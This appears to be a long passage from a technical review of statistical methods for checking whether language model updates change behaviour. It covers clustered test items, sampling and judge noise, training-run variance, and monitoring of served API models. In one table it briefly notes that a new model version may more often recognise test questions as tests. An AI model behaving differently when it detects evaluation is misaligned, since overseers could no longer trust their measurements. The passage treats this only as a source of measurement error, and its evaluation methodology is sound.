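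In the simulations, the pooled test had the most power when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the max-drop test had the most when only one did. Fisher's method came between them. The table shows two of the real comparisons, both involving models that store some of their numbers at 8-bit precision.

| Model | Net loss | Pooled p-value | Max-drop p-value | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
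| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit memory of earlier tokens | 0.29 points | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.076 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 points | 0.21 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The first row is the basis for the claim that the method can detect a loss of 0.3%. Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 15%, although they found that the rate is usually lower. To guarantee 5%, the threshold for each p-value would have to be 1.7%. The 0.29-point loss would then not be significant, but the 0.11-point loss still would be. The two low p-values for the 0.11-point loss come mainly from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, where the compressed model lost 17 correct answers and gained 4. The largest net loss was on mathematics problems, but the model lost 303 correct answers and gained 270, a difference that could be due to chance.

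The true loss in these models is also unknown, so a single significant result does not give a detection rate. With a standard error of 0.14 points, the pooled test would detect a true loss of 0.29 points about 64% of the time. The smallest loss it would detect 80% of the time is about 0.36 points.

### Whether a loss of 0.3% matters

A loss of 0.29 points means about three more wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The test checks only whether the loss is real. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge that a model with some loss can still be useful if it runs faster, but their test has no margin for weighing the loss against the added speed.

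Given a margin, their data can be used to test whether the loss is small enough to accept. The 90% interval for the loss runs from about 0.05 to 0.52 points. With a margin of 1 point, the loss is small enough to accept, whether or not it is real. With a margin of 0.1 points, the result is inconclusive.

They recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip, since only flips affect McNemar's test, and they nearly halved one large benchmark this way while keeping 86% to 89% of its flips. Removing those questions also nearly doubles the net difference in percentage points, because the same flips are divided by a smaller total. If the test has a margin, it should be widened to match. For example, a 2-point margin on the full benchmark should become almost 4 points on the shortened one.

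### From planted changes to ordinary updates

Planted changes may be easier to detect than the changes that ordinary updates cause. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained for narrow purposes, including some trained on bad medical advice. The training left strong traces in the models' activations, even when the models processed unrelated text. An AI agent that could see these traces identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. The paper warns that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat tuning. Its evidence concerns activations, so it does not show how much easier the changes are to detect in the models' answers.

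The false-alarm rate carries over to a real update better than the miss rate does. A negative control compares an unchanged model with itself, so its false-alarm rate should still apply when the prompts, settings and servers stay the same. A miss rate applies only to the kind of change the researchers planted. For example, Kaplan's questions detect a rise in self-interest after training on harmful advice, but an update that makes a model more sycophantic might not affect the answers.

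A team can make its positive controls more realistic by planting the change in its own update. Kaplan recommends training the model twice, with and without the questionable part of the data, and comparing the results. The team could also add a small, known share of harmful examples to its usual training data and check whether its test detects the effect. Either experiment shows how well the test detects a change the team has thought of, but the team can't measure how often the test misses side effects that nobody has thought to plant.

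## Where evaluation items are not independent

Most of the formulas so far assume that each prompt contributes separate evidence. Many test sets break this assumption because they contain groups of related items, such as Kaplan's six paraphrases of each question. Leaving aside dependence over time, the common sources of dependence are as follows.

| Related items | What they share |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of one question | The subject, so a model that refuses one paraphrase tends to refuse the others |
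| Questions about one passage | The passage, so one misreading can spoil several answers |
| Translations of one source | The underlying problem and its difficulty |
| Repeated samples of one prompt | The model's probability of giving each answer to that prompt |
| Turns of one conversation | The earlier turns, which influence every later answer |
| Responses rated by one scorer | The scorer's strictness and blind spots |
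| Responses from one training run | Random choices in training, such as the order of the examples |

One benchmark can have several sources of dependence. In the translation task in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), models translate the same English sources into 29 languages and back, and one panel of three language models scores the results. An unusually hard source can lower the scores in all 29 languages, and a bias shared by the whole panel affects every score.

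### Effective sample size

A cluster is a group of related items. Take *m* clusters of *k* items each, for a total of *n* = *mk*. Every score has variance σ², any two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ, and different clusters are independent. The variance of a cluster's total is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

variance of one cluster's total = kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ² = kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

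The overall average is the sum of the *m* totals divided by *n*, so its variance is

m × kσ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If the items were independent, the variance of the mean would be σ²/n, so clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The effective sample size, *n* divided by this factor, is the number of independent items that would provide the same amount of information.

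With 30 questions, six paraphrases of each and a correlation of 0.6 between paraphrases of the same question, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4. The 180 prompts give only as much information as 45 independent ones, and the standard error is twice what a formula that assumes independence gives. A 90% interval of ±3 points becomes ±6, so a claim of equivalence within 5 points fails even if the observed net difference is zero.

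More paraphrases would help little, because the effective sample size of 30 questions cannot exceed 30/0.6 = 50 however many the team writes. If the team instead spread its 180 prompts over 60 questions with three paraphrases each, the effective sample size would be 82.

In a comparison of two versions, ρ is the correlation between the per-prompt differences, which may be much lower than the correlation between the scores. If the same questions are hard for both versions, subtracting one score from the other removes much of what the paraphrases share. The remaining correlation comes from questions on which the update changed the model's answers, probably to several paraphrases at once.

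A same-model control can't reveal this problem, because two runs of an unchanged model differ only through random sampling, which is independent from one paraphrase to the next. The control can have the right false-alarm rate even when the intervals for a real update are far too narrow.

### Passages and translations

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the social sciences' standard correction for clustered data to language model evaluation. He compared the usual standard error with a clustered one for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard errors below are in points on a 100-point scale, and the last column is calculated from their ratio.

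| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | About 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | About 700 |

The correction is hard to guess in advance. If all clusters in a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply a correlation of about 0.5 for DROP but only 0.1 for RACE-H, although both test reading comprehension. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for Llama 3 on such benchmarks were probably too narrow. His ratios apply to a single model's score. He gives a formula for the difference between two models' scores, but no measured ratio.

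### False passes and false alarms

When the standard error is too small, both kinds of test reject their null hypotheses too often, so the team is more likely to pass a harmful update and to block a tolerable one. In the paraphrase example, the team believes its 90% interval is ±3 points, so it declares equivalence within 5 points whenever the observed difference is between −2 and +2. If the true difference is exactly 5 points, it wrongly declares equivalence about 18% of the time instead of at most 5%. A relevant-difference test with the same margin raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 8 points in either direction. At a true difference of 5 points, that alarm is false and occurs about 21% of the time.

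Ignoring the pairing between versions usually makes the standard error too large, the opposite of ignoring clusters. The team then wastes data and more often ends up undecided, but its error rates stay below 5%. If it ignores both pairing and clusters, the two mistakes partly cancel, and the team cannot tell from the result which is larger.

### Prompt noise and sampling noise

Repeated samples of one prompt are a cluster whose correlation the team can measure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of prompts, and prediction noise, which comes from the model's random choice among answers to the same prompt. For pass/fail scores, same-model controls measure both parts. If the runs are independent, the variance of a per-prompt difference between two versions divides as follows:

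- Prediction variance is the average churn of the two controls, one for each version.
- Data variance is the excess churn minus the square of the net difference.

For the earlier update that raised the refusal probability from 0.9 to 1.0 on half the prompts and lowered it to 0.8 on the rest, the prediction variance is 0.17 and the data variance is 0.01, for a total of 0.18. The correlation between repeated samples of one prompt is the data share of the total, 0.01/0.18 ≈ 0.06. With ten samples per prompt, even this small correlation inflates the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of 1.5. If the team treats ten samples of each of 1,000 prompts as 10,000 independent items, it calculates a standard error of 0.42 points instead of the correct 0.52.

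Wang measured these components across more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. In one comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, it was about a sixth. When prediction noise is this much larger, sampling each prompt several times and averaging is almost as good as adding prompts. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and averaging as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

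These results come from tests of correctness, so they may not hold for refusals or toxicity. Wang also did not correct for clusters of related questions. Averaging over samples does not remove the dependence between paraphrases or between questions about the same passage.

Lowering the temperature to make answers less random is a poor substitute for averaging. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. It also tests the model at a setting that users may not have.

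### A shared scorer

When one scorer rates every response, all the items belong to a single cluster. No calculation on those ratings can show how a different scorer would have rated the same responses, so the team needs at least one more scorer to find out.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge 141 responses from four chat models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in strictness between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses for another 17%. Variation between repeated ratings by the same judge contributed less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the correct ones were about two to three times as large. Kaplan gives the shortfall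 as 40% to 60%. The 141 responses answer only 36 different prompts, which may add further clustering.

In a second experiment, Messing drew samples from 4,676 comparisons between chatbot answers to estimate the average verdict over three judges and five wordings of the judging instructions. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage. With 2,000, they contained the target average only 78% of the time, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around that one judge's average, which differed from the target. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found a similar pattern on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, where differences in judges' strictness made up over 94% of the variance in the benchmark score at the default setting.

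These figures describe the error in one model's score. A comparison of two versions is less affected by judge error, because a judge's constant strictness cancels in the net difference. A judge's preference for one version's style doesn't cancel, and Messing acknowledges that his model has no term for it. His percentages therefore can't show how much wider the interval for an update should be. A team can measure this by having several judges score both versions and checking how much the net difference varies between judges.

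### Why more items cannot replace more runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights. These choices affect every response the resulting model gives. Wang notes that his prompt-by-prompt estimate of noise does not work for training runs, because it assumes that the randomness acts separately on each prompt.

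Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe this situation with a model of two levels. The true score of a run is the average for its training method plus a random run effect with variance σ². The measured score also contains item noise with variance *v*, which shrinks as the test set grows. With *n* runs of each method, and separate test items for every run,

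variance of the difference between methods = 2(σ² + v)/n

Adding items reduces only *v*, while adding runs reduces the effect of both *v* and σ². In the next table, the true refusal rates of runs of the same method vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The intervals use the *t* distribution to account for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from a few runs.

| Runs per method | Prompts per run | Standard error | 90% interval |
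|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.8 points | ±5.2 points |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.8 points | ±1.4 points |

Using a hundred times as many prompts narrows the interval by about 15%, whereas using five times as many runs narrows it by almost three quarters. Only the design with ten runs could establish equivalence within 2 points, unless the few runs in the other designs happened to give unusually similar results.

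Knopov and Shvai's main example compares two ways of training an image classifier, with two runs each. The score was AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1. The averages, 0.702 and 0.708, differed by less than the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043, which was too wide to establish equivalence. Item noise made up about 14% of the variance between runs, so an unlimited test set would have narrowed the interval by at most about 7%. In simulations based on these runs, two runs per method established equivalence about 3% of the time when the methods were equally good, and reaching 80% power would take 12 runs per method.

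The figure of 12 is uncertain because it relies on a variance estimated from only two runs per method. That estimate could be far off, so the requirement could be as low as 4 or in the hundreds. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method. They tested the procedure on 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. When they planned the main experiment from the variance in a five-run pilot, it had 60% to 66% power instead of the intended 80%. Planning from an upper confidence bound for the variance raised the power to between 78% and 80%, but took about one and a half times as many runs.

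Run noise also differs greatly between tasks. Across 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 points on another. On the second task, showing that two methods are equivalent to within 1 point would take more than 600 runs of each.

A team needs several training runs only for a claim about a training method. As with calibration samples, the variation between runs does not matter for a claim about one model the team has already trained.

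### Remedies for clustered items

The simplest remedy is to average within clusters. In the paraphrase example, the tester averages the difference between versions over the six paraphrases of each question, then runs TOST on the 30 averages. This requires no estimate of ρ. If the clusters differ in size, though, a passage with 3 questions gets as much weight as one with 30, so the result is an average over passages instead of questions.

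Cluster-robust standard errors keep the original weights. Let *d* be the difference on one item and d̄ the average over all items. Miller's formula for paired comparisons is

SE = √[ sum over clusters of (total of d − d̄ within the cluster)² ] / n

If the differences in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, their deviations add up before the formula squares them, and the standard error rises, whereas unrelated deviations mostly cancel. For clusters of equal size, the result is almost the same as averaging within each cluster first. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates paired intervals and accounts for repeated answers to the same item. Its documentation attributes Miller's threefold increase in the standard error to repeated sampling, but that figure comes from DROP, where questions are clustered by passage.

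When a result's uncertainty has no simple formula, as with the largest drop among ten behaviours, the tester can use a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. Each resample draws questions at random and includes all the paraphrases of each. If the claim also covers new training runs, the bootstrap must also resample runs. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with large run noise, 95% intervals from resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, however many runs there were. Resampling both runs and items raised this to 94% or 95% with five to eight runs. These intervals were too wide when most of the noise was specific to one run on one item, because resampling both runs and items counts that noise about three times.

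A multilevel model estimates a separate variance for each source of noise, such as prompts, judges and repeated answers. Its advantage is that the team can calculate in advance how much each extra item or judge would improve precision. In Messing's safety example, replacing one judge and one wording with three of each would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, would reduce it by only another 5%. The model depends on assumptions about how the sources combine, and it cannot estimate a variance well from a handful of judges. With three judges whose strictness follows a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of strictness runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

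### When there are few clusters

All four remedies depend more on the number of clusters than on the number of items. For an average over *m* clusters, cluster-robust errors and the bootstrap both tend to give only about (*m* − 1)/*m* of the true variance, which is half of it when there are two clusters. The normal critical value of 1.645 is also too low when there are few clusters. Together, these two problems raise the error rate of each one-sided 5% test to about 6% with 30 equal clusters and about 11% with five.

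If the cluster averages are roughly normal, the tester can correct this by multiplying the variance by *m*/(*m* − 1) and using the *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. For five clusters, the critical value is 2.13. The correction restores the 5% error rate, but the wider interval makes equivalence harder to establish. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 83.5% of the time when each method had two runs and run noise was large. They recommend intervals based on the *t* distribution when there are three runs or fewer.

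No formula can correct for a rare kind of cluster that is missing from the sample. If 5% of training runs fail badly, a sample of five runs will contain no failure 77% of the time. The runs will then look consistent, and the method may pass an equivalence test that it should fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal distribution for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred data points. By that standard, 180 prompts built from 30 questions are too few for such intervals, whichever correction is applied.

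### A fixed benchmark or new prompts

Whether clusters of prompts matter depends on the claim. If a team claims only that the update made little difference on these particular prompts, the choice of prompts is not a source of error, because the same paraphrases would appear in every repeat and only the answers would vary. If the claim covers other prompts of the same kind, the team has to include data noise, the error that comes from the choice of prompts, and allow for clusters.

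The table shows both standard errors for the update that raised the refusal probability on half of the 1,000 prompts and lowered it on the rest. The prompts are independent of one another.

| Samples per prompt | Claim about these 1,000 prompts | Claim about new prompts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 points | 1.34 points |
| 10 | 0.41 points | 0.52 points |
| 100 | 0.13 points | 0.34 points |

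Repeated sampling can make the estimate for a fixed set of prompts as precise as the team likes, but the standard error for new prompts can't fall below 0.32 points unless the team adds more prompts.

Published intervals do not always match the claims readers draw from them. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, bases its intervals only on reruns of those tasks. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also accounted for variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

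The opposite mistake is to include noise that a fixed benchmark does not produce. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, most of the BERT models correctly classified the same sentences. The scores therefore varied less between runs than they would have with a new set of sentences for each run. Knopov and Shvai calculated that 5 runs per method were enough to establish equivalence within 1 point on that fixed test. Including the noise from choosing new sentences would have raised that to 20 runs.

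A release decision usually concerns future requests, so the relevant standard error is the one for new prompts. That standard error applies only to prompts like those in the test set. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech. Its score can be very precise, but adding any number of prompts from the same source would not show how a model handles coded hate speech.

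## Served models over time and the failure of stationarity

Nearly all the tests described so far assume stationarity, which means that nothing except the update changes while the team collects its scores. A team can come close to meeting this assumption if it runs the model on its own machines, but it usually can't check the assumption if it uses a provider's API, the interface through which software sends prompts and receives replies. At least six things can change between two measurements.

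| What can change | Example | Check that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrains the model but keeps its name | Run both sets of weights on one server |
| Serving software and hardware | A new type of processor replaces a failed one | Rerun the old version |
| System prompt and settings | The provider adds an instruction to be brief | Repeat the test with the old prompt and settings |
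| Scorer | The language model that grades replies gets an update | Rescore stored replies |
| User prompts | Users start to send more borderline requests | Rerun a fixed set of prompts |
| Recognition of tests | The new version more often treats test questions as tests | Compare with prompts from real use |

Comparing a served model's behaviour on two dates measures the combined effect of these changes. That may be enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the service has changed, but a developer deciding whether to approve an update needs to know how much of the difference the update caused.

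### Two published versions of GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of a served model, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. The most striking result, reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, was that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

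The original test used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a follow-up test with 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On this evidence, GPT-4's default guess had changed, but its arithmetic was no worse.

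Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their own test, on which accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. If the March version did as well on primes as before, it must have got about 70% of these composites right, far more than in the follow-up test. The choice of numbers probably explains the gap. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random, and about 67% of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. The follow-up test excluded every number with a factor below 30, so the March version could not rely on the last digit.

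Their code test had a similar weakness. They counted an answer as correct only if an online judge could run it exactly as written, and on 50 problems GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed all text that was not code, its success rate was 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. An unpaired 90% interval for that rise runs from about 2 to 34 points, so its size is uncertain. The formatting change would still have mattered to a customer whose software expected bare code.

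Other changes are harder to dismiss. On 1,506 survey questions, the share that GPT-4 was willing to answer fell from 97.6% in the March version to 22.1% in the June version. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between the two versions. Two runs of its March version disagreed on 2.8% of questions and two runs of its June version on 7.0%, so the change between versions exceeded the average disagreement within a version by about 22 points.

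Chen and colleagues reported the size of each change but set no margin. Any reasonable margin would lead to the same verdict on GPT-4's willingness to give opinions. OpenAI offered both versions as separate, dated snapshots, so the updates were not silent.

### Tests for any change in a served model

Several companies may serve the same open model, whose published weights provide a fixed reference. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) checked whether providers' commercial endpoints, the addresses at which they serve models, produced the same distribution of text as Meta's released weights. In the paper's simulations, the test took about ten completions per prompt from each source and compared them using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), with a kernel that counts the positions at which two completions match. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints for four Llama models failed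 the test. Chance alone would produce one or two failures at the 5% level.

This test's null hypothesis is that the model has not changed at all, with no margin for small differences. In simulations, it detected a single brief round of fine-tuning on code more than half the time, even though its prompts came from Wikipedia. It can also miss real changes. When it compared completions character by character, it detected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B every time but an 8-bit version only 7% of the time.

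Gao and colleagues also estimated how far each endpoint was from Meta's weights. Some were further than a different model would have been, but the researchers did not test these distances against a margin. The test can't show whether a provider has compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the sampling settings.

For a closed model, the only reference is usually the endpoint's own past behaviour. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes two monitors that request a single token at a time. One uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible tokens, which some providers return with each reply. Log-probabilities vary slightly between calls even when the model hasn't changed, so the monitor tracks their averages. Sampling GPT-4.1 hourly costs about $0.14 a year.

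The second monitor, B3IT, works without log-probabilities. It searches for "border inputs", short prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose the two tokens start level and a change in the model raises the score of one of them by *g*. At temperature *T*, that token's share of the replies becomes

1 / [1 + exp(−g/T)]

With *g* = 0.02, the share rises from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, which is closer to ordinary use. The monitor can therefore detect changes that no user would notice.

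Border inputs differ from model to model, so B3IT needs a new search for each endpoint. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, instead use the same prompts everywhere. Every few hours, their monitor sends 800 requests and converts the first token of each reply into a vector. It compares this "fingerprint" with an earlier baseline by their energy distance, which for each prompt is

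2 × average distance between the two samples − average distance within each sample

The monitor computes a p-value by shuffling the labels of the two samples. It uses e-values to combine successive p-values, and the evidence accumulates like the bettor's wealth in Richter and colleagues' test. When the researchers deliberately changed the model, software or numerical precision, the monitor detected each change at the next hourly fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

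Shuffling assumes that replies to the same prompt are independent. If a provider spreads requests over different machines and the mix varies from hour to hour, an endpoint can fail the test repeatedly without any lasting change. This could explain why, in November 2025, Leshin and colleagues saw alarms for nearly every fingerprint of one provider's Kimi K2 endpoint but none for the endpoint run by the model's developer. They acknowledge that such randomness makes it hard to distinguish a change from constant instability. The monitor also reuses each baseline for many comparisons, so one unusual baseline can lower a series of p-values.

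All these methods test for any change, and most look only at the first token. An alarm is a reason to run an equivalence test on behaviour scores, but it can't replace that test.

### Confirmed changes and inferred ones

A statistical alarm shows that the outputs changed, but proof of the cause usually has to come from the provider. After Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. Together AI had publicly announced one of the changes that Chauvin detected, in which it redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Chauvin infers the undisclosed changes from the outputs alone.

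Developers' accounts of degraded service are stronger evidence. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. In a passage quoted by InfoQ (2025), the company's engineers explained that symptoms and their frequency differed between platforms, so users' reports did not point to a single cause. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. If an affected request were 20 percentage points more likely to fail, the average score would drop by only 3.2 points in that hour and by less at other times.

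A second set of faults affected the programming tool Claude Code in spring 2026. According to LeadDev, on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium; from 26 March, a bug made the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning; and on 16 April, a new system prompt limited replies between tool calls to 25 words. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that this instruction alone lowered an evaluation score by 3%.

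InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights and the API did not change, so a test through the API would probably have missed all three faults. Anthropic reported that its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. Each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule, which made the overall decline look broad and inconsistent.

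A reported change in GPT-4o is much less certain. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used GPT-4o to judge an AI agent that was learning which of 11 answering strategies to prefer. The agent practised on text tasks and then on visual ones, and a "coupling coefficient" measured how much the text practice altered its final preferences. Over eight repetitions in May 2026, the coefficient averaged 1.176 and ranged from 0.74 to 1.74. In June, under the same snapshot name, it was exactly zero in all eight repetitions. A test of the null hypothesis of no change gave a p-value below 0.0001, and Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the model.

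The p-value treats the 16 repetitions as independent. But the eight in each month share a date and an access route, so each month is a single cluster for a claim about change over time. Liu also accessed GPT-4o through a reseller, which could itself have changed something. On 27 June, five repetitions through another service, under the same snapshot name, averaged 1.254.

A coefficient of exactly zero is also suspicious, because the agent chose strategies at random while it learned. Its final preferences should have differed at least slightly with and without the first round. Elsewhere in the study, Liu excluded a GPT-4o result of exactly zero as a data artefact. A fault in the requests or the code could explain the June result just as well as an update by OpenAI.

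### Server differences larger than the margin

Even a team that controls the weights can run into this problem. Kaplan found that the scores of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, which are separately started copies of the same serving set-up. Suppose a team tests the old version on one instance and the new version on another, with a margin of 2 points. Then

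observed difference = effect of the update + difference between instances + sampling error

More prompts reduce only the last term. If the instances can differ by 3 points in either direction, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true fall of 3 points, even with a million prompts, so no result could establish equivalence within 2 points. The team could show a change larger than the margin only if the whole 90% interval lay more than 5 points from zero.

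Running both versions on the same instance removes the effect of differences between instances. Kaplan did this in his tests with reasoning off, but his main tests with reasoning on compared models across instances.

The true effect of the servers may be smaller than 3 points. The differences between instances were only just statistically significant, and were no longer so when Kaplan excluded replies based on a misreading of the question. But the same arithmetic applies to any unmeasured shift as large as the margin.

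### Dependence over time

Temporary faults also make responses close together in time more alike than responses far apart. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat a deployed model's outputs as a dependent process, in which earlier exchanges can influence both the next prompt and the next response.

Suppose consecutive scores have a correlation ρ of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Every score then has correlated neighbours on both sides, so in a long series the variance of the average is

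(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × (ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …)] = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the last factor is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so the variance is three times the naive value and 1,000 responses carry as much information as 333 independent ones. If the team ignores this, an equivalence test will pass a version that has changed by exactly the margin about 17% of the time instead of 5%. The factor depends on the correlations at all steps, not only the first. If the correlation were 0.5 at one step and zero after that, the factor would be 2.

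Block resampling is a bootstrap that keeps this dependence by cutting the series into blocks of consecutive responses and resampling whole blocks. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the correlation. In this example, blocks of five responses reproduce a factor of only about 2.2, while blocks of 20 reproduce 2.8. Self-normalisation is an alternative that doesn't require the tester to choose a block length.

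Both methods assume that the dependence stays the same throughout the period, so neither can handle a trend. Suppose gradual changes at the provider raise the refusal rate by 6 points over a week, and the team tests the old version in the first half of the week and the new one in the second half. The two averages will differ by about 3 points even if the update had no effect. Block resampling would barely widen the interval, because the trend has a standard deviation of less than 1 point within each half, compared with 30 points for individual scores at a refusal rate of 90%.

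The solution is to randomise which prompt and version the team runs at each moment. Shuffling the records after the run leaves the 3-point bias in place and keeps the dependence from showing up in the calculation.

### A relevant change at an unknown date

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can also change a model while a tester is still collecting a sample. If the refusal rate falls by 4 percentage points halfway through, the sample's average falls by only 2. The paper's method tests for any change in text features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary.

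Quanz and Dette's relevant-difference test estimates the unknown date from the data. It works in three steps.

1. For every possible date, calculate the difference between the average scores before and after it. Multiply the difference by the share of observations before the date and the share after it, so that a few unusual scores at either end do not dominate. The date with the longest weighted difference is the estimate.
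2. Estimate the squared size of the change at that date from dot products, as for mean vectors. Leave out products that combine observations close together in time, because their correlation would bias the estimate.
3. Compare the estimate with the margin, using self-normalisation.

Quanz and Dette prove that in large samples the error in the estimated date of the change is too small to affect the last step. The date itself still affects precision, since a change 90% of the way through the series gives a standard error about 1.7 times as large as a change in the middle does.

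The test assumes a single change, with stationary noise before and after it. A fault that appears and is later repaired makes two changes. For example, if the refusal rate falls by 6 points for 20 days in the middle of a 100-day series, splitting the series at the best single date gives a difference of only 2 points between the average rates before and after. With a margin of 3 points, the test would probably miss the fault.

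### Checking every day

Quanz and Dette's test works on a finished series, whereas a monitor has to decide again whenever new data arrive. If a team repeats an ordinary 5% test as data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty. Xie therefore recommends methods whose guarantees hold no matter when the tester checks the data.

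Richter and colleagues' e-process has such a guarantee, but it loses power over a long period in which the model stays the same. The best bet during that period is zero, yet the test still subtracts the tolerance from log wealth on every prompt. With a tolerance of 0.0038, log wealth falls by 3.8 over 1,000 prompts. If the model then changes, log wealth has to grow by 6.8 instead of 3.0 to raise an alarm, which takes more than twice as long.

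To avoid this, the monitor can start a new bet with a wealth of 1 each day, keep the old bets running and raise an alarm when their total wealth reaches 1,000. While the change stays within the tolerance, the total grows by at most 1 a day on average, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. This guarantee replaces the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and it suits a service that runs for years. Both guarantees require the change to stay within the tolerance on each new batch, whatever happened before. A temporary server fault can break that condition even if the model's weights have not changed.

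### Controls for a moving service

Interleaving two versions is the best way to protect a comparison between them. The team sends each prompt to both versions within seconds of each other, in random order and, if possible, on the same servers. Any trend or fault that affects both versions equally then cancels in the paired difference.

If the team tested the old version last month, it can rerun that version today and subtract the shift:

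effect of the update = (new today − old last month) − (old today − old last month)

When the rerun covers every prompt, last month's results cancel out, leaving only today's comparison. When the team can rerun only some prompts, last month's results are still useful. Suppose the new version answers all 1,000 prompts but the old version answers only 250 of them again. With a churn of 7.2% between versions and 5% between runs of the old version, the standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 0.85 for a full rerun. Subtracting the shift assumes that it is the same for both versions.

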